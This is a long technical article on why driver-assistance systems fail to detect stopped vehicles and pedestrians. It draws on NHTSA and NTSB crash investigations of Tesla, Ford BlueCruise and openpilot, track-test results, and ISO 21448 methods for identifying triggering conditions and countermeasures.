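NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. It concluded that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The inquiry led Tesla to recall more than two million cars in December 2023, nearly all of its US fleet, although no part had broken. Quartz reported that NHTSA then opened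 a new inquiry into whether the recall's software update had solved the problem. The update was meant to keep drivers attentive, not to improve their cars' object recognition.

The law still leaves NHTSA to decide how well a system should perform. A wheel should not break, but no rule sets the share of stopped cars that adaptive cruise control must detect.

### A lorry across the road near Williston

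On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NTSB investigators found from the car's data that he was using Tesla's adaptive cruise control and its lane-keeping function, Autosteer. The car was travelling at 74 mph and did not slow down, give a collision warning or activate its emergency brake.

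A reconstruction estimated that the driver had about 10.4 seconds to see the lorry and react. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared stops from 74 mph in about 68 metres, a distance it covers in roughly two seconds at that speed. An attentive driver would therefore have had more than enough time to stop.

The NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and did not identify this one. Mobileye, which supplied the camera's recognition software, said at the time that its emergency braking covered only rear-end collisions. Tesla instead said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, added that the radar filtered out objects that looked like overhead signs, to avoid false braking.

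These explanations involve different parts of the system. If the detector had never learned to recognise the side of a trailer, a darker sky would not have helped. If the radar software discarded the trailer as a sign, the sensor had measured it and the failure came in later processing. All of these explanations may be partly true, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reasoned that emergency brakes of that generation were built to prevent rear-end collisions and could not be expected to work reliably when a vehicle crossed the car's path. The NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation as causes, but it also blamed the car's design for letting the Tesla driver stay disengaged for long periods. In March 2019 another Tesla with Autopilot engaged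 drove under a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver.

### Two Fords and the cars they did not detect

The best public record of what a production system detected before a crash comes from Philadelphia. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at about 72 mph and pushed it into a disabled Toyota Prius. The drivers of the two stationary cars died. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reproduces the Mustang's combined camera and radar log of the vehicle ahead.

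| Time before impact | Vehicle ahead, according to the log |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | Moving, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None |
| 0.4 s | Stationary, 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 s | Stationary, 8 m ahead |

The log also gives a confidence level from 0 to 5. The emergency brake requires level 5, but every entry showed 0, including those just before the impact. The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The Ford's system generated a request for a collision warning in the last fifth of a second before the impact, and investigators do not know whether the driver received the warning.

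Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the Ford would have had to start about two seconds before the impact to stop in time. If it had braked fully when the stationary Elantra first appeared in the log, it would still have hit the car at about 64 mph.

The investigators found no mechanical problem that contributed to the crash. The variables that monitor the camera for blockage were normal, the emergency brake was switched on, and the car had no outstanding recalls. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems combining radar and camera to be confident enough to brake for a stationary car in such conditions, given the high speed, the darkness and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. The cruise control was no help either, because by design it ignores stationary vehicles at such speeds. (The NTSB puts the limit at 65 mph, while NHTSA gives 62 mph.)

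It is still unclear which stage failed to identify the Elantra as the vehicle ahead. The Ford tracked several objects, but the module recorded only the one it had selected as the vehicle ahead. An entry of "none" could mean that the camera's detector missed the Elantra, that the software discarded its radar echo as roadside clutter, or that the software tracked the Elantra but did not place it in the Ford's lane. The recording covers only two seconds before the crash, so investigators could not tell when the Genesis moved aside and exposed the stopped car.

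A week earlier, another Mach-E using BlueCruise had hit a stationary Honda CR-V at nearly 75 mph in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. This Mach-E recorded less about what its sensors detected. A motorist who had swerved around the Honda moments before did not remember seeing any lights on it.

NHTSA upgraded its BlueCruise inquiry to an engineering analysis in January 2025. It covers about 129,000 Mach-Es and lists four crashes, including these two. The agency wrote that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be factors.

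### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Its most advanced driver-assistance product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver remains responsible. Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility has deteriorated and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of this software in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that the agency still has to analyse. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately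 before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The alleged defect is the failure to detect and report poor visibility. Requiring a system to do this is more practical than requiring its camera to see through glare, since a driver who is warned in time can take over. Recognising glare also keeps the tracker from treating an empty image as evidence of an empty road.

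Tesla began work on an update to the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars. The agency also suspects that the crash count is too low, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently.

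An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the American site Electrek. One request concerned an internal Tesla document about radar. The inquiry also covers a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla had until 12 August to answer.

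Radar works in glare and dust, and it might have kept track of some of the vehicles ahead in these crashes, but it would not necessarily have prevented the crashes. The Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia had radar and still hit stationary cars, so a second sensor helps only if the software acts on what it measures.

### An add-on system and five crashes

The company comma.ai sells a windscreen-mounted device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. Its open-source software, openpilot, interprets camera images and sends commands through the car's own steering and speed controls. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 30,000 devices on 21 September 2026. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency listed five crashes, two of which killed three people in total, and that 11 other people were injured. The agency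 wrote that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

The wording does not make clear whether the problem was detection or response. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch coverage, notes that comma.ai's website lists stationary vehicles in the lane among the things that can impair openpilot's cruise control. The company also says openpilot deliberately limits how hard it can brake, so a car could recognise a stopped vehicle correctly and still hit it.

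One of the fatal crashes appears to be a collision in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. A Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that other developers had modified. If the modification changed how the software detects vehicles or brakes for them, the crash is weak evidence about comma.ai's own version.

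For all five crashes, it is also uncertain whether openpilot was engaged and which functions it controlled. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* describes the system as "powered on or engaged" at the time, and a device can be powered on without controlling the car. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), from a Chinese trade publication, explains that in some models openpilot only keeps the car in its lane, while the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control follows traffic and brakes. In such a car, the manufacturer's system might be the one that failed to respond. The article also notes that some of the vehicles ahead may have been slow or merging rather than stopped.

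### Braking for nothing

Unneeded braking is harder to investigate than a collision because it often leaves no damage and no obstacle to photograph. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Teslas that braked unexpectedly while drivers were using driver assistance. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars, and knew of no resulting crashes. By August it had received more than 750 complaints, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

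The complaints followed Tesla's removal of radar, but the timing alone does not show that the change caused the braking, because Tesla's fleet had also grown and publicity encourages owners to complain. A driver who reports braking on a clear road cannot know whether the software detected a nonexistent object, misjudged the speed of a real one or reacted to a wrong speed limit.

An earlier Tesla recall shows that an ordinary software error can produce the same symptoms. In October 2021 the company recalled nearly 12,000 cars being used to test an early version of FSD. After an update, two chips in the car's computer could stop communicating. The neural networks then ran irregularly and calculated wrong speeds for other vehicles, which could trigger false warnings and emergency braking. This was a fault in ISO 26262's terms, and Tesla corrected it within days.

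In 2015, Honda recalled about 20,000 Acura cars in the United States because their emergency braking system could mistake a metal fence or guard rail beside the road for an obstacle and brake hard. The same kind of radar confusion produces ghost objects along guard rails. The recall clearly concerned a performance limitation, because the system could make this mistake with every part working.

Honda has been less willing to accept that other complaints point to a defect. NHTSA has been investigating unexpected emergency braking in Honda's Accord and CR-V since 2022, and in 2024 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of almost three million cars. Honda suggested that some owners who complained did not properly understand the system and its limitations. Even if that is true, it is a weak defence under a statute that covers performance, because a driver's understanding does not change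 the danger to the car behind.

The public may not learn why a car stopped, even when it had no visible reason to. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from its reports, so the crashes are not evidence of false detections.

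### Track tests with pedestrians

A track test removes most of these uncertainties. Engineers know where the obstacle is and whether the system is switched on, and they can repeat the same drive towards the obstacle many times. The table gives results from the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund.

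| Test | Cars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, 2019: adult crossing by day, 20 mph | 4 | Avoided the dummy in 40% of runs |
| AAA, 2019: child stepping out between parked cars by day, 20 mph | 4 | Hit the dummy in 89% of runs |
| AAA, 2019: pedestrians at night | 4 | Systems ineffective |
| IIHS, 2022: adult in the road at night | 23 | 4 rated superior, 7 advanced, 8 basic, 4 no credit |
| IIHS, 2025: adult crossing at night, in various clothing, 25 mph | 3 | Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs, Mazda in 88%, Subaru in one run |

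Performance at night varied widely between models on sale at the same time. The two night tests do not show how much the technology improved between 2019 and 2022, because different organisations ran them with different cars, speeds and scoring methods. The Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, was one of the four cars with the top rating in 2022. The IIHS test ran at no more than about 37 mph with a pedestrian dummy, so it had little bearing on how the system would handle a stationary car when approaching it at 72 mph.

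In 2025, the IIHS tested whether reflective clothing helps driver-assistance systems detect pedestrians. Its engineers moved a dummy across the path of a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester under different levels of street lighting. They dressed the dummy in dark or reflective clothing, including an outfit with reflective strips like those road workers wear. Such strips make a person much easier for a human driver to see, but they made the dummy harder for the Honda and the Mazda to detect, and these two cars often did not slow down for it.

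Nobody outside the manufacturers can say exactly why. The strips may have been so bright in the headlights that the camera lost the outline of the body, or the training images may have contained too few people dressed this way. A dummy also moves less naturally than a person, which could affect a system that uses limb motion. The Subaru's results show that sensors already on the market could avoid the problem. The finding is worrying because road workers and emergency crews wear such clothing for protection and spend much of their time on foot near traffic.

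A new US standard makes some of these tests legal requirements. As issued by NHTSA in 2024, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 would require emergency braking in all new cars from September 2029. The system would have to avoid hitting a stopped car at up to 50 mph without the driver's help, remain active at up to 90 mph, and respond to pedestrians in the dark. The standard also limits unneeded braking, which it tests by driving the car over a steel plate and between two parked cars. The NTSB concluded that the emergency brakes in the two Ford crashes likely could not have handled the conditions, but that the new standard addresses those conditions.

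### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

These failures do not mean that drivers would be safer without emergency braking. The largest US study, published in 2025 by a partnership between NHTSA and car makers, covered 98 million vehicles. It found that emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle in front by 46 per cent in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in models from 2021 to 2023.

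Drivers who choose safety equipment may already be more careful. To allow for this, the researchers compared how often equipped cars hit another vehicle from behind with how often they were hit from behind themselves. A car's emergency brake can prevent the first kind of crash but has little effect on the second, so the second can be used to measure the car's exposure to traffic.

The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and less certain. The same study found a 9 per cent reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles. A 2022 IIHS study of nearly 1,500 pedestrian crashes found that cars with pedestrian braking had 27 per cent fewer such crashes. It found no benefit on unlit roads in the dark, where the track tests had also found weaknesses. About three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

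In 2024 the IIHS reported finding no convincing evidence that Level 2 systems, which combine adaptive cruise control with lane centring, prevent crashes beyond those that emergency braking and similar functions already prevent. Unlike emergency braking, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed continuously, so if it fails to detect a stopped car, it keeps driving towards it, and the driver may have stopped watching.

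### Why crash reports rarely identify the algorithm

A missed detection, a deleted track, a suppressed radar echo and a misjudged path all result in the car not braking. To tell these failures apart, investigators would need the original images and radar data, the detections from each sensor, the tracks with their existence probabilities, and the decision that followed. The NTSB had much of this data for the experimental Uber car in the Tempe crash, but production cars seldom store it.

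A normal crash recorder saves about five seconds of speed, braking, steering and seat-belt data. This data can show that the car did not brake, but it doesn't include a list of the objects the system detected. US rules do not require manufacturers to record what a Level 2 system detected, and the NTSB has asked NHTSA to change this. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash recorded an unusual amount of data, but it saved camera images only once a second, at 120 by 160 pixels. Investigators could not tell from these images whether the Elantra's lights were on or only reflecting the Ford's headlights.

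Many crashes never reach the investigators. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, but they can only report the crashes they know about. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* points out that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Of the 35 crashes Ford reported up to the end of 2025, it learned of 16 from drivers or their representatives. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will report more crashes than one that relies on phone calls, even if its system is safer.

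The rule also does not cover crashes in which the driver was steering and controlling the speed and automatic emergency braking failed to detect an obstacle. In police records, these crashes look like ordinary rear-end collisions.

### The inattentive driver

In almost every crash of a Level 2 car into a stationary vehicle, an attentive driver could have braked or steered away. The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's central screen. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Ford's driver-monitoring system classified her as attentive for the last five seconds before the crash because she was facing forward, probably with the phone in her line of sight.

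Neither car braked for the stationary vehicle in front of it, and the NTSB gave the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it did not list the equivalent failure, and instead blamed excessive speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise. Whether the NTSB lists such a failure therefore seems to depend on what else went wrong in the crash.

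Crash records also make recognition failures look rarer than they are. Suppose a system fails to respond to 1,000 stopped cars, and the drivers brake in time in 990 of these cases. Only the other ten become crashes, all involving an inattentive driver, although the system failed a hundred times as often as the drivers did. NHTSA's figures for Ford show a similar pattern, with 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash across BlueCruise cars and comparable models. Many owners said that the cruise control had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle and that they had to brake hard.

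The driver's inattention may be partly a result of the system's usual reliability. Someone who has watched a car stop correctly behind hundreds of vehicles has little reason to expect that it will fail to stop behind the next one. In its Autopilot inquiry, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half of them, in many cases because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the rest, the Tesla hit something in front of it that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. These crashes happened only because the system did not respond and the driver did not notice.

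## Identifying the conditions that trigger a limitation

Engineers developing a driver-assistance system have to find the conditions in which it will fail before anyone has crashed. ISO 21448 describes a process and several methods for doing this, but any one method will leave some kinds of condition undetected.

### The process in ISO 21448

The standard arranges the work as a loop, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe clause by clause. The table applies it to an emergency brake.

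| Step | What engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specify (clause 5) | Describe the function, its design and where it should work | The brake works from 5 to 80 km/h, by day and night |
| Identify hazards (6) | List hazardous behaviours, rate them and set acceptance criteria | No braking for a stopped car; hard braking on a clear road |
| Find causes (7) | Look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and judge the system's response | The detector misses unlit cars |
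| Modify (8) | Improve the system or restrict its use, then update the specification | Add training images of unlit cars |
| Test (9 to 11) | Test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones | Approach unlit dummy cars at night; drive long distances on public roads |
| Decide on release (12) | Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Compare the test results with the acceptance criteria |
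| Monitor (13) | Look for new problems in cars on the road | Examine incidents that customers report |

If the risk is too high at any point after the hazards are known, the engineers modify the system and repeat the steps, including the hazard analysis, because a modification can create a new hazard. For example, a detector trained on more unlit cars may start to report dark patches of road as cars, which would make the vehicle brake when nothing is in the way.

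Often no single company can do all of this. A supplier may develop a detector without knowing which cars will use it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* explains that the supplier then documents its assumptions and the triggering conditions it has found, and the car maker checks whether the assumptions hold in the finished vehicle. One such assumption might concern the windscreen, whose optical properties can affect the camera behind it.

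### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a stopped car with its lights on, in clear weather | Area 2: an unlit car across the lane at night, once engineers have found that the detector misses it |
| Unknown | Area 4: a stopped car towing a boat, which nobody has considered but the system handles | Area 3: a condition that defeats the system and that nobody has considered |

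Analysis and testing move scenarios from area 3 to area 2, and modifications move them from area 2 to area 1. In the 2025 track tests, reflective clothing made pedestrians harder for two cars to detect. That scenario was in area 3 for anyone who had not thought of it, and the tests moved it to area 2 without making any car safer or more dangerous. The number of known hazardous scenarios can therefore depend on how thorough the search was.

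### Reasoning forward from the sensor

A camera needs contrast between an object and its background, so engineers can list the conditions that reduce contrast, such as darkness, fog, dark paint or a dirty windscreen. For each condition, they work out what the detector would output and how the car would react.

*The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) proposes a structure for such lists. A "state tree" sorts possible sources of failure into the self (the car and its sensors), the environment and the target (the object the car should detect). A "factor tree" then traces how these sources combine. Glare, for example, occurs when sunlight (environment) saturates the camera (self) and hides the target. For the stopped car at night, the self branch would include the camera's exposure time, the environment branch oncoming headlights, and the target branch dark paint and switched-off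 lights. Finally, a statistical model estimates the probability of detection from these values.

The trees make it harder to forget a whole category of conditions, such as reflections from the car's own bonnet. Williams reports no experiments, so nobody knows whether engineers find more conditions with the trees than with an ordinary checklist. The framework covers only the perception task, so engineers need another analysis to find out whether a missed object affects braking.

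It is hard to predict from physics what a neural network has learned. Low contrast explains why a dark car is hard to detect at night, but an engineer reasoning from contrast would probably have wrongly expected reflective strips to help.

Conditions can also trigger a limitation in combination, and twenty conditions with only two settings each have more than a million combinations. The 2024 analysis of software that plans a car's path therefore simulated extreme values of conditions such as friction, wind and load only two at a time. A search by pairs could miss the stopped car at night, which involves darkness, switched-off lights and an unusual angle together.

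That analysis did find problems that better recognition would not solve. The planner looked six seconds ahead, so a fast car might be unable to stop for stationary traffic just beyond that horizon. On ice that limits braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, this would happen above about 65 km/h. The resulting crash could look just like a missed detection in a crash report.

### Reasoning backward from a hazard

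Engineers can also start with what the vehicle must not do. They take an intended behaviour, such as braking for a stationary vehicle, and vary it with guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" to get no braking, too little braking and too much braking. They then trace each behaviour to its possible causes in a fault tree, a diagram of the lower-level errors that can produce a higher-level one.

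Czarnecki and Kuwajima add time to the fault tree. For each hazardous behaviour, they derive the weakest precondition, meaning the broadest set of error sequences that would cause it. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h confirms a detection for 0.3 seconds, then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It travels 4.2 metres during the confirmation and 12.1 metres while braking, or about 16 metres in total. If the detector could have found a stopped car 40 metres ahead, it can miss that car for 24 metres, or 1.7 seconds, before braking alone can no longer prevent a collision.

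When the exact set of hazardous sequences is too difficult to calculate, the method uses a larger set that contains all of them and some harmless ones. The resulting requirement is safe but stricter than necessary.

At this speed and with this braking, the limit of 1.7 seconds applies whatever causes the misses, including causes nobody has thought of. But engineers still have to find out which conditions make the detector miss a car for that long, and how often those conditions occur.

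### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats a vehicle as a set of control loops, in which controllers send commands and receive feedback. Engineers use it to find unsafe commands, which can occur even when every part works. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a Level 4 self-driving car and a single hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian.

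The researchers first identified two hazardous behaviours: failing to stop for a pedestrian in the lane, and leaving the lane towards a nearby pedestrian. For each command in the control loops, they considered what would happen if it was missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. They found 14 unsafe commands and set aside two that involved a remote human operator.

The other 12 led to 103 "loss scenarios", each describing how an unsafe command could arise and cause harm. In one, the car does not brake because its estimate of its own motion is poor. Analysing the object detector alone would not reveal that scenario.

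Only 55 of the 103 scenarios could involve a triggering condition. The rest mainly concerned failures of control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers. Graubohm and colleagues linked the 55 to 18 triggering conditions, such as low sun. Some conditions applied to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions.

STPA starts from a list of hazards and does little to find them. If the engineers forget a hazardous behaviour, they also miss every scenario and triggering condition that follows from it. The method gives no probabilities either, so it cannot show whether low sun matters more than rain.

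Graubohm and colleagues disagree with critics who say that STPA leads to haphazard brainstorming, because the engineers look for causes of specific unsafe commands. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to check whether an STPA was thorough, or how well the method scales, given that a single hazard and two behaviours already produced 103 scenarios.

### Learning conditions from recorded data

Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, measured the influence of conditions on a lidar detector with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities. Two lidar experts decided where the arrows should go, for example from weather to the state of the road, from there to reflections, and from reflections to missed objects. The probabilities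 came from counting objects in recordings, mostly of motorways near Stuttgart:

*P*(miss | condition) = missed objects in that condition / all objects in that condition

Repeating the count for each area of 20 by 10 metres around the car produced a map of where the detector missed the most objects. The detector missed more of the objects that were further away, and more of those that were largely hidden.

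Counting is unreliable for rare conditions. If the recordings contain two cars in tunnel lighting in one of these areas, the only possible miss rates are 0, 50 and 100 per cent. Counting also gives no miss rate for a condition that the experts left out of the diagram.

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) addressed those omissions in a follow-up paper, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*. They calculated the probabilities from 80 per cent of the data and then searched the other 20 per cent for scenes that fitted the network poorly. They flagged a scene if more than 5 per cent of its objects had results as unlikely as the rarest 5 per cent in the first part of the data. A scene with 40 objects would need at least three such results.

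This left about 3.7 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for experts to inspect. Among the scenes flagged for missed objects, the experts found a possible new condition in 33 and no explanation in 29. They named dense traffic and vehicle size most often. They also noticed cars loaded on a trailer, and several errors in the labels.

To test a suggested condition, the researchers added it to the network and checked whether fewer scenes were flagged. They accepted traffic density because adding it reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25 per cent, but rejected whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving because adding that increased the number by 29 per cent. This result is weak evidence about driver-assistance radar, whose software often discards stationary objects on purpose.

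Adee and colleagues point out that traffic density may only be a proxy for an unrecorded cause. They could not determine whether city driving matters, because only 863 of roughly 200,000 data points came from cities. A method like this cannot find a condition missing from the recordings, such as an unlit car across a motorway lane.

### Searching data from customers' cars

Customers' cars encounter rare conditions far more often than test cars do. Suppose a condition occurs once in 10 million km. A test fleet that drives 5 million km has a 39 per cent chance of encountering it at least once, while 100,000 customers who each drive 12,500 km a year would together encounter it about 125 times a year.

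Those 125 cases are hard to find because a missed object leaves no entry in the object list, so engineers have to rely on indirect signs. The driver may brake hard while the list is empty, the camera and radar may disagree, or an object may first appear at close range when the system should have detected it much earlier. The last of these happened in the Philadelphia crash, where the log first lists the stationary car at 15 metres.

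These signs appear only if at least one sensor works or the driver reacts. If the camera and radar both miss a stopped car in the next lane and the driver has no reason to react, the data look the same as on an empty road. Fleet data therefore reveal conditions that make one sensor fail more readily than conditions that make all of them fail.

### Confirming a suspected condition

Engineers still have to establish whether a suspected condition contributes to hazardous behaviour. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes tests in which engineers add the condition to a scenario, compare the result with the function's normal performance, and vary the condition to find the level at which it starts to have an effect.

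Driving recordings alone can be misleading. If drivers switch on their lights when it rains, rain may appear to make cars easier to detect. *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) applies causal theory to this problem, using data from a driving simulator, where engineers can add rain and leave the lights off.

To find out when a detector misses a stopped car, testers would vary the darkness, the car's lights and its angle independently. Two settings for each give eight set-ups. If the detector misses the car only when all three conditions are unfavourable, it would be wrong to record "darkness" alone as the trigger, and a test with a lit car at night would wrongly suggest that the problem was solved.

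### A complete entry for the stopped car

The entry below is for an imaginary car with a camera and radar, travelling at 50 km/h.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limitation | The camera's detector finds too few unlit cars at unusual angles. The radar software ignores stationary objects that it has not tracked while they were moving. |
| Triggering condition | An unlit road at night, and a car standing at an angle across the lane with its lights off, already stationary when it comes into view |
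| Wrong output | No vehicle ahead until the distance is less than 16 metres |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car brakes too late or not at all. Adaptive cruise control may accelerate. |
| Affected scenarios | A car left in the lane after a breakdown or crash, especially when the vehicle in front swerves and reveals it. A queue is less critical if the radar tracked its last car while it was slowing down. |
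| Evidence | Night-time tests of detectors, manuals that warn of stationary vehicles, and the Philadelphia crash log, although investigators could not tell whether that car's lights were on. Still missing: results from the eight set-ups with this detector. |
| Countermeasures | More training images of unlit cars, radar software that keeps stationary objects when the camera image is dark, a lower maximum speed at night, driver monitoring, and a search of fleet data for late detections |

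The limitation has two parts because, if the car can brake on radar alone, neither part by itself would stop it from braking. The entry also records where the problem should not occur, so that a later test can disprove the entry. Engineers can reuse it as a test scenario, as *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) recommends for triggering conditions in general. The entry lacks a measured failure rate for the condition.

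### Better sensing and narrower limits of use

Engineers can address the limitation itself by retraining the detector, changing the radar software or adding a sensor, such as a thermal camera that detects a warm engine. But a new sensor has its own limitations. A thermal camera can miss a car that broke down hours ago, because its engine is cold. Changing the radar software to keep more stationary objects also brings back some of the unnecessary braking for bridges and drain covers that the filter prevented.

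Restricting the function means allowing it only where it works well enough. ISO calls the permitted conditions the operational design domain. They can include road types, weather and speeds. If the detector finds unlit cars at a distance *R*, the car can stop in time only if

*v t* + *v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *R*

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. With *R* at 40 metres, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the limit is about 83 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, it is about 67 km/h.

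A restriction works only if the car can detect the relevant condition in advance. The car can measure darkness but cannot detect in advance that an unlit car is standing ahead, so the restriction has to apply on every dark road, which motorway drivers may find unacceptable. Switching off emergency braking at night would not be sensible, because the system still prevents some collisions in the dark and drivers gain nothing by losing it. Restrictions therefore suit adaptive cruise control and lane centring better than emergency braking.

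The engineers who set the limits must also know where the detector falls short. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report when an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs.

A limit that exists only in the owner's manual is weaker still, because drivers can easily ignore it.

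### Handing control to the driver

At Levels 1 and 2 the driver is already responsible, so handing over control means the system warns the driver and stops steering or controlling speed. This is a reasonable response to a sensor covered in ice, because the system can detect the blockage and the driver can see the road.

Handing over to the driver does not help with a silent miss, because a system that has not detected the stopped car will not start a handover. Even a correct warning may come too late. At 72 mph, the speed of the Ford in Philadelphia, a driver who takes three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake travels 97 metres before the brakes take effect. Stopping takes another 65 metres, so the warning would have to come more than 160 metres before the obstacle.

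Handovers also create a hazard that ISO calls mode confusion, in which the driver believes a function is active when it is not. For example, a driver who misses a quiet tone may wait for the car to brake after the system has switched itself off.

### When driver monitoring falls short too

Driver monitoring is meant to ensure that the driver is ready to respond when the system misses an object. Some systems check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, while others use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes.

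In ISO's example of a Level 2 motorway system, the sensing and its safeguard fail together. One condition makes the car follow a wrong path, while another keeps the driver camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive.

Suppose the system fails to respond to one stopped car in 100, the driver is inattentive 5 per cent of the time, and the driver monitoring misses a tenth of that inattention. If the three are independent, they coincide once in 20,000 encounters with a stopped car. But low sun could blind the front camera and also make the driver put on sunglasses, which hide the eyes from some driver cameras. If all the system's failures happen in low sun, and the monitoring misses half of the inattention there, the rate rises to one in 4,000. Engineers who analyse the two cameras separately would miss this increase.

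Inattention also depends partly on the system. ISO notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in a system's performance, so better sensing may lead drivers to watch the road less. The monitoring measures only where drivers look or what they touch, which is why the driver in Philadelphia passed as attentive.

Some drivers deliberately defeat the monitoring. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 gives the example of a substitute hand that fools a steering-wheel sensor, and excludes this as "feature abuse". The published standard also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. This exclusion is questionable because manufacturers can foresee such tricks and other road users bear part of the risk.

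### Monitoring after the sale

In 2022, ISO added a clause on the operation phase, under which manufacturers are to watch for new problems in the field, evaluate them and resolve them, for example with a software update. This is the only countermeasure that can address new kinds of vehicle or clothing that appear after release.

The weakness of identifying conditions after release is that customers and other road users encounter them first. Manufacturers also need to hear about them, and Ford learned of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes only weeks after they happened. An update that corrects a failure in one condition can make the detector worse in another, so it needs the same analysis as the original software.

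### Conditions that nobody has listed

One objection to this process is that engineers cannot list conditions they do not know about. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* calls the number of real-world triggering conditions infinite and concludes that nobody can cover them all manually. Adee and colleagues also accept that their network might be incomplete even after many revisions.

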